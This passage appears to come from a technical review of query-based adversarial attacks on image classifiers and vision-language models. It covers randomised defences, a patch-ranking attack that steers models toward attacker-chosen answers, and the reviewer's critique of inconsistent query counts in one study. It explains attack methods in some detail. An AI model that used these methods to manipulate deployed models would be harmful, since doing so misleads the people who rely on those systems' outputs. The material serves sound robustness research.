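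A wrong rejection only wastes queries, but a wrong acceptance moves the attack to an image that is closer to the original and no longer adversarial. The attack continues from there, and its reported distortion keeps falling. Evaluators working with a randomised model therefore have to test each final image several times, or they may count failures as successes.

Attacks that average many labels are less affected by a single wrong label, but only if their test changes are large enough. In the earlier example, HopSkipJumpAttack's test changes were about 1/5,700 of a brightness step per colour value. The defender's noise would be more than 14,000 times as large, so the labels would contain almost no information about the test changes. Larger changes would help, but the boundary may not be flat over the greater distance.

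The region-based classifier in Vo and colleagues' tests takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. This gives more consistent answers than a single noisy classification but requires many more computations per query.

Some evaluations of random defences apply the defence only after the attack has finished. In 2026, Ai and colleagues, who attack models that answer questions about images, randomly rotated their finished adversarial images. The similarity between the model's answer and the attacker's chosen text fell by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the finished images were robust to rotation, but it doesn't show whether the attack could have found them if the model had rotated every query.

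### Evidence from vision-language models

Large vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. CLIP, which matches images with captions, is an intermediate case because it can act as a classifier and return a single label. Xu and colleagues' ray-search attacks work on CLIP when it is used this way, as do the attacks Salmani and colleagues tested in 2025 on CLIP with and without additional training for the task. Salmani and colleagues left models that write free text, such as LLaVA, for future work.

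Unlike an ordinary hard label, a written answer can provide a signal that improves gradually, like a class score, even though the attacked model reveals no scores. Ai and colleagues use a separate text model to compare answers by meaning, and keep a change if it brings the answer closer to the target text or further from the original answer. They also judge success by similarity, requiring at least 0.8 to the chosen text for a targeted attack. Unmodified images already score between about 0.37 and 0.52 for the text "Unknown".

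The finding that image regions differ in importance seems to hold beyond image classifiers. Ai and colleagues' attack divides each image into 49 patches and alters up to four of them, starting with those that affect the answer most. On four models and three tasks, similarity to the target text was 0.80 to 0.88 with this order and 0.67 to 0.74 with a random order. Noise spread over the whole image took about twice as many queries and gave worse results under the same limit on the change to each colour value. QEBA, an attack adapted from image classifiers, reached a similarity of 0.70 to 0.77 on three of the models, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the patch attack.

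The query counts that Ai and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with their settings. They state that an attack usually takes 100 to 300 queries, and one comparison lists 150. But their settings call for 49 queries to rank the patches, then 100 updates per patch with 200 random changes in each update. Even one update after the ranking would take the total to 249 queries, and fully optimising a single patch would take 20,000 more than the ranking. They also give two different running times, 2.4 minutes and 3 to 10 seconds. Ranking the patches may well help, but the query counts can't be compared with those for image classifiers.

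Other recent work on these models uses surrogates instead of queries. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), for example, improves attacks that transfer from one model to another. This work doesn't test how an attack should move along a decision boundary. Ai and colleagues don't test this either, because they limit the change to each colour value from the start and don't try to reduce it afterwards. The models they attack, including BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V, date from 2024 or earlier. It is therefore unclear whether the rules for choosing step sizes and reducing distortion that work on ImageNet classifiers would save queries on current vision-language models.
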